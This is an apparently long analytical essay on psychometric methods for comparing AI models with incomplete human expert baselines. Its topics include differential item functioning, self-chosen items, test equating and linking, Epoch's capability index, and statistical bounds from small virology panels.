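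Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for differential item functioning in two tests. They had answers from 931 pupils to a 22-item school chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-item mathematics part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. For every item, Zeinfeld and colleagues predicted the chance of a right answer from the score on the remaining items, then checked whether knowing that the test taker was a chatbot improved the prediction.

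It did so noticeably for 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items. The chatbots had an unexpected advantage on some and a disadvantage on others. Two neighbouring chemistry items illustrate the size of the effect:

| Item | Pupils right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% |

Judging which item was harder from the chatbots' results would give the reverse of the order for pupils. As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, the only items it often flagged by mistake were three poor ones, one of which was among the ten. A simpler and more common method raised many false alarms.

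Chemistry experts who studied the flagged items thought that the chatbots did well where formal rules apply and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. If that holds for virology, where 221 of the 322 questions include an image, the share of image questions in an expert's subset could affect whether the expert or the model appears better. Newer language models may no longer have some of these weaknesses, but any uneven performance across question types, including new strengths, is a problem for IRT.

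Other studies compare the order of difficulty across a whole test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares 18 open language models with published results from human test takers. The match was closest on English reading questions for learners, where correlations between a language model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders, the correlations were negative, so those language models tended to be more confident in the right answer on questions that children found harder. The study tested only small and medium-sized language models, which had to answer with a single letter, but the larger ones among them did not correlate better.

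Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more data, fitting Rasch difficulties to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six tests. These difficulties mostly had little relation to signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade or the number of steps in a solution. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, but on several other tests questions with longer answers were slightly easier. Since answer length and school grade are poor stand-ins for how people would perform, this is weaker evidence of DIF than Zeinfeld and colleagues' results. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between people's own difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and difficulties fitted to 35 language models' answers.

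Other evidence suggests that language models can preserve the human order of question difficulty. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) found that difficulties estimated from six language models agreed closely with those from students in college algebra. Adding simulated answers to a small human sample raised the correlation between its estimates and the reference difficulties from 0.89 to 0.93. However, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that how well language models preserve the human order varies widely between subjects and tests, so they may not preserve it for virology.

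Even translating a question can change its difficulty substantially. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, 48.3% of the items showed significant DIF, and the average shift was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. If shifts between experts and language models were random and as large as in the mathematics set, they would add an error of about 0.3 logits to a comparison on 20 items. The shifts may not be random in a tailored subset, because items on one technique could share a feature that favours either the experts or the models.

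*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that nobody should treat AI scores on human tests as equivalent to human scores until someone has shown that the items measure the same thing in both. This seems right for personality tests, but some claims about laboratory troubleshooting don't need that evidence. If GPT-5.5 solved more of an expert's 20 problems than the expert did, it did better on those problems, even if they were hard for different reasons. Differential item functioning (DIF) becomes a serious objection when someone uses a fitted ability estimate to predict results on items the expert never answered.

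DIF can also be a sign that a test measures several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited the safety test HarmBench and found that 13 of 398 items worked differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when every item counted towards one score. When it split the items into three groups by the kind of response they call for, the same method flagged only one item. Splitting virology items by technique or by whether they include an image might help in the same way.

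A small panel gives too few answers to check each item for DIF, but enough to check groups of items. Thirty experts who each answered 32 virology questions would give roughly 660 answers to questions with images and 300 to questions without. An evaluator could then check whether GPT-5.5's lead in logits is similar in both groups.

### When experts choose their items

The likelihood is calculated only from the observed answers. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when missing answers can validly be left out if test takers choose their own items. Given the observed answers, the choice must not depend on the test taker's ability or on how they would have done on the omitted items. Bradlow and Thomas conclude that the usual IRT models do not solve the problem created by choice.

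To see how people choose, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked students which items they would prefer to answer, then made them answer every item. According to Pena and colleagues, the experiment involved 225 students and pairs of items. In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, yet 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on item 11, so they had chosen badly. Students who preferred item 11 did better than the others on both items. The choice therefore revealed something about ability that an analyst who saw only the chosen answers would miss. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (1995) conclude that a test with a choice of items can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary.

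Bradlow and Thomas also simulated the effect of letting people choose items, using 5,000 test takers who each answered 50 compulsory items and one item from each of 75 pairs. When people could tell which item they would get right, the Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of the items, including the compulsory ones. When the choice depended on ability and difficulty instead, the model overestimated the difficulty of hard items and underestimated the difficulty of easy ones.

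SecureBio's virologists named their areas of expertise and SecureBio then picked the questions, so they had less control than those students. But the procedure works as intended only if experts know what they are good at, and that knowledge violates Bradlow and Thomas's condition for any claim about the whole test. The resulting error probably favours the experts. Suppose they would answer 50% of random items correctly, but 60% of the items in their chosen areas. The items then look 0.4 logits easier than they are for the panel as a whole, and a language model that scores 60% on everything looks no better than the experts, although it would beat them by 10 percentage points on random items.

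Several statisticians have tried to model the choice itself. One approach that Pena and colleagues describe adds a personal choice effect, γ, to the ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ − γ))

One method improved the estimates in some simulations, but its creators accept that it still fails when Bradlow and Thomas's conditions aren't met. Another method gives parameters to every possible selection of items. If people choose 20 items out of 50, it needs about 94 trillion parameters, and its creators recommend ten test takers for each. Pena and colleagues use which items people choose together as a clue to difficulty. This improved the estimates in simulations with 1,000 test takers, many more than any expert panel has.

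Culpepper and Balamuta (2017), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, instead avoid the missing data by having test takers answer two items and then choose one of them. The analyst therefore sees both answers and the choice.

When answers are already missing, an analyst can at least try several assumptions about them. In the PISA analysis described earlier, Robitzsch used a parameter for how strongly knowing the answer affects whether a pupil leaves the question blank. Zero means no effect, and a negative value means that pupils skip more often when they don't know the answer. The median across countries was −2.61 for questions with written answers and −0.48 for multiple choice. Estimating this parameter takes thousands of pupils, so an analyst with a small panel has to set it to a range of plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

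The earlier expert saw 20 items, got 8 right and skipped 6, while the language model got half of the 20 right. If the items are equally hard and skipping had nothing to do with knowing the answer, the expert is 0.29 logits better than the language model. If the expert would instead have got every skipped item wrong, the expert is 0.41 logits worse, so we can't tell from these answers which of the two is better. A language model that got 75% right would be ahead by 0.81 logits under the first assumption and 1.50 under the second, although with so few answers the expert's standard error would still be about half a logit.

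## Test equating and linking: when two scores can be treated as the same

Examination boards often have to compare people who answered different questions. A board can't reuse last year's paper, so it writes a new version, called a form, to the same specification. One form usually still turns out harder, so a candidate who scores 30 on the harder form may know more than one who scores 32 on the easier form. Equating adjusts scores for this difference, so that a score on one form can replace a score on the other for any purpose. Linking is the wider term for relating scores on different tests, including tests not designed to match.

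Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the practice to Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US Army used to select soldiers in the First World War. To prevent cheating, the test's makers assigned items at random to several forms. They then checked how hard the forms were and treated raw scores on the forms that passed this check as interchangeable.

In an incomplete expert baseline, each expert may have answered a different form, or set of items. Comparing a model with one expert on the items they both answered needs no equating. Equating matters for comparing experts with each other, for instance to find the best one, or for estimating what an expert would have scored on the whole test.

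### Who takes which form

If one group averages 24 marks on form X and another averages 28 on form Y, the forms could differ in difficulty or the groups could differ in ability. Exam boards separate these two effects by controlling which candidates take which form.

| Design | Who takes what | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | Everyone takes both forms | Fatigue or practice affects the second form |
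| Counterbalanced | Half take X then Y, half take Y then X | Everyone still sits two tests |
| Randomly equivalent groups | Each candidate gets one form by lot | Needs more candidates |
| Different groups with an anchor | Each group takes its own form, and both answer the same anchor items | Relies on the anchor to show how the groups differ |

The last design is closest to an expert panel divided by specialty. If one group does better on the anchor items, the board attributes part of that group's lead on the main test to ability. The anchor therefore has to resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. Moses gives the traditional minimum as 20 items or 20% of the test, and recommends screening the anchor for items that work differently in the two groups. At SecureBio's pace of 15 to 30 minutes per question, 20 anchor items would take each expert five to ten hours.

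### Converting a score

Suppose a board gives candidates one of two 40-item forms by lot. Form X has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 6, while form Y has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. Mean equating adds the 4-mark difference to every score on X, so 30 on X becomes 34 on Y. Linear equating also allows for the difference in spread:

*y* = μ(Y) + [σ(Y) / σ(X)] × (*x* − μ(X))

Here μ is a form's mean and σ its standard deviation. A score of 30 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, and the equivalent score on Y is 28 + (5/6) × 6 = 33. However, a perfect 40 on X converts to 41.3 on Y, which is above the maximum.

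Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching scores with the same percentile rank. If 84% of candidates score 30 or less on X and 84% score 33 or less on Y, a 30 on X is equivalent to a 33 on Y. The method can fit a curved relationship, but it needs many more candidates because it estimates the whole distribution of scores, not just its mean and spread.

When different groups take the two forms, an analyst can convert X to the anchor and then the anchor to Y. Suppose the group that took X averaged 11 on the anchor with a standard deviation of 3, and the group that took Y averaged 12.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Then:

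30 on X → 11 + (3/6) × (30 − 24) = 14 on the anchor

14 on the anchor → 28 + (5/2.5) × (14 − 12.5) = 31 on Y

The answer is 31 rather than 33 because the group that took Y was stronger, which explains part of its higher average. The calculation assumes that each of the two conversions would have been the same in the other group.

IRT linking uses item difficulties instead of total scores. Fitting a Rasch model to each group separately produces two scales with different zero points, so the analyst shifts one scale until the anchor items match on average. If three anchor items have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 logits on one scale and 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 on the other, the shift is 0.6. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a single item about sentiment to link a scale built from language models' ratings of comments to one built from people's ratings in this way. With only one anchor item, the analyst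 can't check the shift against other anchors. If the models interpret that item differently from people, every other comparison between the scales is off by the same amount.

### The conditions for equating

Moses lists six conditions that two test forms and the conversion between them must meet for their scores to be treated as the same, and describes these conditions as ideals that real tests rarely satisfy perfectly. When experts answer subsets of a test that differ in length, those subsets meet few of the conditions.

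| Condition | Meaning | Expert subsets of unequal length |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms measure the same knowledge | Plausible for subsets drawn by lot, doubtful for subsets tailored to specialties |
| Same conditions | Time limits, aids and instructions match | Possible within one panel |
| Equal, high reliability | Both scores are precise, to the same degree | Fails |
| Equity | No test taker has a reason to prefer one form | Fails |
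| Population invariance | The conversion is the same in every group | Likely to fail for tailored subsets |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original | Depends on the method, not on the subsets |

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers. It rises with the number of items. If one subset is *k* times as long as another with reliability *r*, and its items are of the same kind, its reliability is

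*k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If 40 items have a reliability of 0.8, ten similar items have a reliability of 0.5. Equating can correct a difference in difficulty between the two subsets, but it can't remove the extra noise in scores from the shorter one.

Under the equity condition, which comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord, it should make no difference to test takers at any level of ability which form they get. Suppose two equally hard subsets have ten and 40 items, and an evaluator passes experts who get more than half their items right. An expert who would get 30% right in the long run has a 5% chance of passing with ten items and a 0.2% chance with 40. An expert who would get 60% right has a 63% chance with ten items and an 87% chance with 40. The weaker expert is therefore better off with the short subset, and the stronger one with the long subset. Strict equity is possible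 only if both scores are free of error or the forms are so alike that nobody needs to equate them. Boards therefore aim to come close, which they can do with two long forms of the same exam but not with ten items and 40.

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) starts from the principle that an equating function must be the same in every population, and proposes measures of how far a link departs from that. Links between subsets tailored to experts' specialties can depart from it a long way. Suppose imaging specialists average 60% on an imaging subset and 30% on a cell-culture subset, while cell-culture specialists do the reverse. Mean equating based on the imaging specialists converts 60% on imaging to 30% on cell culture. Based on the cell-culture specialists, it converts the same 60% to 90%. If the two groups are equally large, equating on both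 combined converts 60% to 60%, which is 30 points away from the right conversion for either group.

An ordinary prediction can't be used as an equating because it isn't symmetric. Suppose scores on forms X and Y in the example have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear prediction for someone who scores 36 on X is 36 on Y, but for someone who scores 36 on Y it is about 32 on X. Predictions move towards the average in both directions, so they don't define a pair of equivalent scores.

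An evaluator who randomly draws subsets of different sizes from one pool of items can still use a weaker form of linking called calibration. Calibration puts the experts' abilities on one scale, usually through item response theory, but with a larger margin of error for experts who answered fewer items. The evaluator can then estimate which of two experts is probably better, but can't treat 60% on 10 items as equivalent to 60% on 40.

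When experts answer tailored subsets with no planned overlap, even calibration requires an assumption about how the specialties compare. The evaluator can still align the score distributions, which Moses calls making the scales comparable. This would match the top tenth of imaging specialists with the top tenth of cell-culture specialists. Two matched experts would rank equally high among their own colleagues, but one might know more virology than the other. Predicting one expert's score on another's subset is also a form of linking, but it normally requires data from people who took both subsets.

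### Equating with small samples

In Livingston and Kim (2010), *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups*, the small samples range from 50 to 400 test takers per form. An expert panel may have 30 people, and if each gets a tailored subset of the questions, a subset treated as a form may have only one test taker.

One way to equate tests with less data is to estimate fewer quantities from it. Livingston and Kim (2008), in *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, fix both ends of the conversion curve in advance, pairing the two maximum scores at the top end, and use the data only to estimate one point in the middle. The curve through these three points is an arc of a circle or, in a simplified version, a straight line between the ends plus an arc.

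In the example, the ends are (0, 0) and (40, 40), and the data supply the pair of means, (24, 28). The straight line between the ends is *y* = *x*, so the middle point lies 4 marks above it. The circle that passes through (0, 0), (24, 4) and (40, 0) has its centre at (20, −46) and a squared radius of 2,516. The simplified conversion is therefore

*y* = *x* − 46 + √(2,516 − (*x* − 20)²)

| Score on X | Mean equating | Linear equating | Circle-arc equating |
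|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 18 | 15.5 |
| 24 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 30 | 34 | 33 | 33.2 |
| 36 | 40 | 38 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 44 | 41.3 | 40 |

The circle-arc method keeps converted scores within the possible range, but it assumes that the ends of the two score scales correspond and that the relationship between the scales curves smoothly in one direction. It also depends on the middle point. With *n* candidates on each form, the standard error of the difference between the two means is √((6² + 5²) / *n*). This is 1.1 marks with 50 candidates per form and 3.5 marks with five, which is nearly as large as the 4-mark adjustment.

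Analysts can also borrow information from earlier equatings. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a bibliography from an American measurement association, summarises a study of this by Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011). Borrowing improved accuracy with new-form samples of 50 or fewer when the new form and its reference form were about equally hard, as the forms in the earlier equatings had been. It reduced accuracy when the new form was much harder. An evaluator with a new kind of expert test may not know which case applies.

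The broadest evidence on equating methods comes from Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*. They split each of 1,000 real exams into two artificial forms that shared some items, and applied 69 methods to samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates. They compared each result with the relationship between scores on the two forms estimated from all the candidates, at least 5,000 per exam. With 100 or fewer candidates per form, one version of Rasch equating and a simple new formula based on odds worked best, and circle-arc equating also did well. Making no adjustment was consistently worse than at least one other method. The IRT methods still worked well when the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

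These results support the Rasch model as a default for sparse data, but not for panels as sparse as SecureBio's. Benton and Carroll's smallest samples had 50 people answering the same form, and their study excluded exams that let candidates choose questions. Livingston and Kim (2009) also note in *New Approaches to Equating With Small Samples* that a small sample may not adequately represent any population, a problem that no formula fixes.

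### Letting AI models connect the experts' subsets

AI models can replace anchor items in a comparison of experts only if the same items are hard for both models and people. A model can answer every question in an afternoon, so its scores show how much harder one expert's subset was than another's, at least for the model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to connect subsets of benchmark questions, with between 3,467 and 4,680 language models per benchmark as "common persons". That makes sense for comparing language models. A small example shows how badly it can fail for comparing people when different items are hard for them than for the models.

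Suppose expert C answers only image questions and expert D answers only text questions, and each gets 50% right. The text questions are one logit harder than the image questions for experts, so D is the better virologist by one logit. For the models, the image questions are one logit harder than the text questions. The figures in brackets show what C and D would have scored on the questions they didn't get.

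| | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert C | 50% | (27%) |
| Expert D | (73%) | 50% |
| Models | 50% | 73% |

An analyst who uses the models as the link concludes that D had the easier questions and that C is better by one logit. From this, the analyst would predict that D gets 27% of the image questions right, when the true figure is 73%. Adding more models with the same weakness would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

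The error in the experts' relative abilities equals the difference between the two subsets' average difficulty for models, minus the same difference for experts. In the example this is −1 − 1 = −2 logits. If the models found every question easier by the same amount, that advantage would cancel out.

Experts and models must agree on how much harder one set of questions is than another, as well as on which set is harder. Suppose the text questions are one logit harder than the image questions for experts but only 0.4 logits harder for models. Expert C gets 62% of the image questions right, and expert D gets 50% of the text questions right. D is actually better by about 0.5 logits, but a link based on the models' results puts C ahead by about 0.1.

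Compressed spacing of this kind is a known problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* reports that language models' answers often vary less than people's, which shrinks the range of estimated difficulties. It also cites a study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam. The shrinkage would be harmful here, although an underestimate would not be if it were uniform across items.

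*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) put people's and language models' answers to questions about computers and mobile devices on one Rasch scale, and also found that the language models' answers varied too little. It measured this with infit, which is near 1 when answers vary as much as the Rasch model predicts. For language models, six of the seven items in each set had an infit below 0.70, while none did in simulations based on the human calibration. The items asked for ratings and did not test knowledge, so the result may not carry over to virology.

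Language models may also agree with one another about how hard questions are and still misjudge how hard people find them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) distinguishes solving a problem from knowing how hard students find it, and investigates whether models share a view of difficulty that differs from real classroom results. With an expert panel, some experts can answer questions from both subsets to check directly whether the difference in difficulty is the same for them as for the models. Their answers would also link the two subsets through people as well as models.

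### Epoch AI's index

Evaluators also link whole benchmarks, because few models have been tested on all of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the two-parameter IRT formula to each benchmark as a whole, so that it predicts a model's average score instead of its chance of getting one item right. The item's discrimination is replaced by the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with the model's capability.

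Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on the steeper ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since the method depends on models that connect one benchmark to another. Epoch AI now maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

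Ho and colleagues' method links benchmarks but doesn't equate them, since a mathematics score can't replace a coding score. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one with images. Because the method uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on the scale come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A ten-point gain might not mean the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

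SecureBio applies the same method to its biology tests to produce a Bio Capabilities Index. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower on the index than older ones from the same family because the newer models refuse risky tasks.

Adding the average expert to such an index would require the gap between experts and models to be consistent across tests, after allowing for the tests' slopes. GPT-5.5's lead over the experts' mean is about 1.0 logits on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 1.3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, 1.4 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and more than 1.9 on World Class Bio. Different slopes could produce that pattern, but so could different experts and tailored subsets of questions, and four averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

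### Human groups as test takers on Epoch's scale

In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the scale by treating each group as if it were an AI model. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them by level of expertise and refitted the formula.

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores used |
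|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

On this version of the scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54 and GPT-5 scored 2.81. The lab concluded that the best models had passed the Domain Expert level in May 2025 and projected that they would reach the Top Performer level around October 2027.

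The lab had first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, because they were easy for people but had been hard for AI. When it kept them, the Average Human came out above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which the formula rated as difficult because models had struggled with them, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. This is the same error as in the C and D example, on a larger scale. The lab then tried assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups moved back above the average person, which suggests that missing data caused much of the problem.

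Removing the eight benchmarks is defensible for a claim about technical and scientific tests, much as a testing board drops anchor items that function differently in two groups. But it removes evidence of what people do better than models. The result can't support a general claim that models have overtaken experts, and the lab limits its claim to technical and scientific skills. A reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, so the group names obscure what the scores show. The lab replied that experts did take these tests and scored lower, but agreed that this doesn't mean models can replace them at work.

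A more basic weakness is that no single person or committee produced any group's full set of scores. The Top Performer combines a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the best player on a benchmark about recognising places. The committee's 79.6% in finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, and its 35% in mathematics is the pooled result of eight teams. The 81.2% for Domain Experts comes from people whose answers helped select the questions. Each group's estimate rests on two to four scores.

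The categories also changed. The same lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) moved the mathematics medallist from Top Performer to Domain Expert, and the 89.8% score on MMLU from Domain Expert to a group of high-school top performers. This second version, written in August, replaces the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. This change let the lab restore the benchmarks it had removed.

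The data filled only 6% of the table of test takers and benchmarks, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of skills. The lab therefore required, for example, that a Domain Expert be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every skill. It also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Because the new index assumes a sensible ordering of the human groups, that ordering can't count as evidence for the index.

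The lab found that the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. The best model also outscored the experts on the underlying tests, with 94.6% against 81.2% on GPQA Diamond and 80.9% against 43.3% on a chemistry test. But the index also places every model since 2023 above the human groups on this skill, although GPT-4, released that year, got fewer than half of the GPQA Diamond questions right. This may be because the formula lets one skill compensate for another, so it can attribute the experts' good results to fluid intelligence instead of scientific knowledge. The lab interprets the models' lead as breadth of recall more than ability to do research.

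Elsewhere, the results varied across the ten fitting runs. In six, the best models were above the Average Human but below the experts on fluid intelligence, and were just reaching the Skilled Generalist on agentic tasks. In the other four, they were still below the Average Human on fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. Both sets of runs fit the observed scores equally well.

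## What a small panel says about a profession

SecureBio's panel would be a small part of the virology profession even if every member had answered every question and nobody disputed the answer key. How well its results generalize to other virologists depends mostly on how many people took the test and how well a few answers measure each person's ability.

### The bound for beating everyone

Suppose a model would outscore a share *p* of all the experts in a profession, and an evaluator draws *n* of those experts at random. The chance that the model outscores all *n* is *p*ⁿ. For a model at the median, the chance of beating five out of five is about 3%. By the usual convention, an analyst rejects any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is the 95% lower bound on the population percentile:

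lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Experts, all outscored | Lower bound on the population percentile |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The bound is the low end of the plausible range, not a best guess. A model that beats all 20 members of a panel may well be at the 99th percentile, but it could also be at the 86th. In a profession of 5,000, about 700 people would then do better than the model. For larger panels the bound is close to 1 − 3/*n*, so doubling the number of experts roughly halves the bound's distance from 1. Showing that a model beats every expert would require testing the whole profession.

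If the model beats 29 of 30 experts instead of all 30, the bound falls from 90% to 85%. On a panel of that size, leaving out the World Class Bio expert who answered two questions would therefore raise the bound by about five points.

The published percentiles help narrow down the size of the virology panel. SecureBio and AI Frontiers together placed six models at 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94%. If all six figures are rounded shares of one panel, the smallest panel that can produce them has 36 members, and the next smallest has 64. If GPT-5.5 was compared with the same 36 people and beat them all, the lower bound on its population percentile is 92%.

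That bound assumes random draws, but SecureBio's virologists were volunteers, so strictly it applies only to virologists who would volunteer. In the earlier example of 1,000 virologists, leading specialists made up 5% of the profession but only about 1% of the volunteers. A model that beat every ordinary virologist and lost to every leading specialist would be at the 95th percentile. It would beat everyone on a random panel of 36 about 16% of the time, but everyone on a panel of 36 volunteers about 69% of the time. A larger volunteer panel would give a higher bound but wouldn't remove the error from relying on volunteers.

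The draws also have to be independent. In an FAQ, SecureBio offered potential question writers $200 for each specialist they recommended who went on to supply at least five accepted questions. This is a sensible way to find virologists, but people tend to recommend colleagues, who may share training and blind spots. If the baseline panel came partly from such referrals, it provides less information than its size suggests. Suppose 36 experts come from 12 laboratories, three from each, and colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.3. The earlier formula for correlated judges, applied within each laboratory, makes them equivalent to about 22 independent experts, which lowers the bound from 92% to roughly 88%.

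### Luck in the panel's top score

A score on a short subset of the test can't prove who is better, though each comparison so far has been treated as if it could. A panel of 30 virologists could all be equally good, each with a true accuracy of 22.1% (the share they would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions). If each answers ten items, each has about a 5% chance of getting at least half right by luck, and there is a 78% chance that at least one of them does.

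| Best score on the panel | Chance |
|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% or higher | 27% |

Nobody on this panel is better than anyone else, though an onlooker would probably think the person with 50% or 60% was the best. If all 30 had answered the full 322 items, the top score would typically be about 27%. The top score on a small, incomplete baseline is therefore a poor measure of what the best expert can do. It also changes from panel to panel. If an evaluator recruited a second panel of the same size in the same way, its top score would be as likely to be higher than the first panel's as lower.

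A better expert can also score below the model by chance, as in the earlier examples with two and 20 items. On ten items, a specialist with a true accuracy of 60% scores below a model at 52% about 37% of the time. If the panel has only one such specialist, the model has more than a one-in-three chance of outscoring the whole panel despite being less accurate than that specialist.

Whether noise raises or lowers the model's percentile overall depends on how ability is distributed. If true accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and short subsets add noise with standard deviation *s*, then a model with accuracy *m* has these percentiles:

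true percentile = Φ( (*m* − μ) / τ )

observed percentile = Φ( (*m* − μ) / √(τ² + *s*²) )

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Noise spreads the experts' scores out. When the model is above the experts' mean, more experts are truly below it than above it, so noise lifts more of them past the model than it drops below it, and the model's percentile appears too low. With τ = 10 points and *s* = 13, a model 20 points above the mean is truly at the 98th percentile but will appear to be at about the 89th. When the model is below the mean, its percentile appears too high.

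The rule can fail when the profession contains a small group of much stronger people. Suppose 90% of virologists have a true accuracy of 22.1% and 10% have 60%. A model at 52% is at the 90th percentile. If each virologist answered only ten items, though, the model would outscore 99% of the ordinary virologists and 37% of the specialists, or 93% of everyone. It would beat all 30 members of a random panel 10% of the time, compared with 4% if their scores matched their true accuracy. World Class Bio, with questions that only a handful of people are expected to answer, may resemble this case more than the normal one.

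### How much virologists really differ

The percentiles of weaker models show roughly how widely the virologists' scores were spread. If those scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation equals a model's lead over the average expert divided by the z-score for the model's percentile.

| Model | Lead over the experts' 22.1% | Percentile | Standard deviations above the mean | Implied spread |
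|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 points | 75% | 0.67 | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5 points | 81% | 0.88 | 18 points |
| o3 | 21.7 points | 94% | 1.55 | 14 points |

A spread of 14 to 18 points overstates the difference between good and mediocre virologists, because part of it is noise from each one answering only a short subset of the questions. Variances add, so subtracting the squared noise from the squared spread leaves an estimate of the variance due to real differences.

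| Items per expert | Noise alone | Real spread if the observed spread is 14 | Real spread if it is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 points | none | 6 points |
| 10 | 13 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 10 points | 15 points |

If each virologist answered six items, the scores would be compatible with virologists who hardly differ, whereas with 20 items each, many of the differences would be real. The number of items per expert therefore matters as much to interpreting the scores as the number of experts.

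These estimates are rough. A normal distribution with a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 16 puts about 8% of virologists below zero, so the real distribution must be skewed. The model's accuracy also varies between matched subsets, which adds noise that isn't shown in the table. The percentiles would be uncertain even with a perfectly random panel. If o3 beat 34 of 36 experts, a 95% interval for its population percentile would run from 81% to 99%.

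*ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, had a much more complete baseline, with eight chemists each answering the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3%, and the best scored 80.0%. On 600 questions, the standard error of one person's score is only about 1.8 points, so the best chemist's lead of 6.7 points over the average is very unlikely to be luck. One of the eight scored 94.1% within his own domain, which shows how far an overall score can understate a specialist's ability in their field. But with only eight chemists, a model that beat them all could be said, with 95% confidence, to outperform only at least 69% of the profession, however many questions each chemist had answered.

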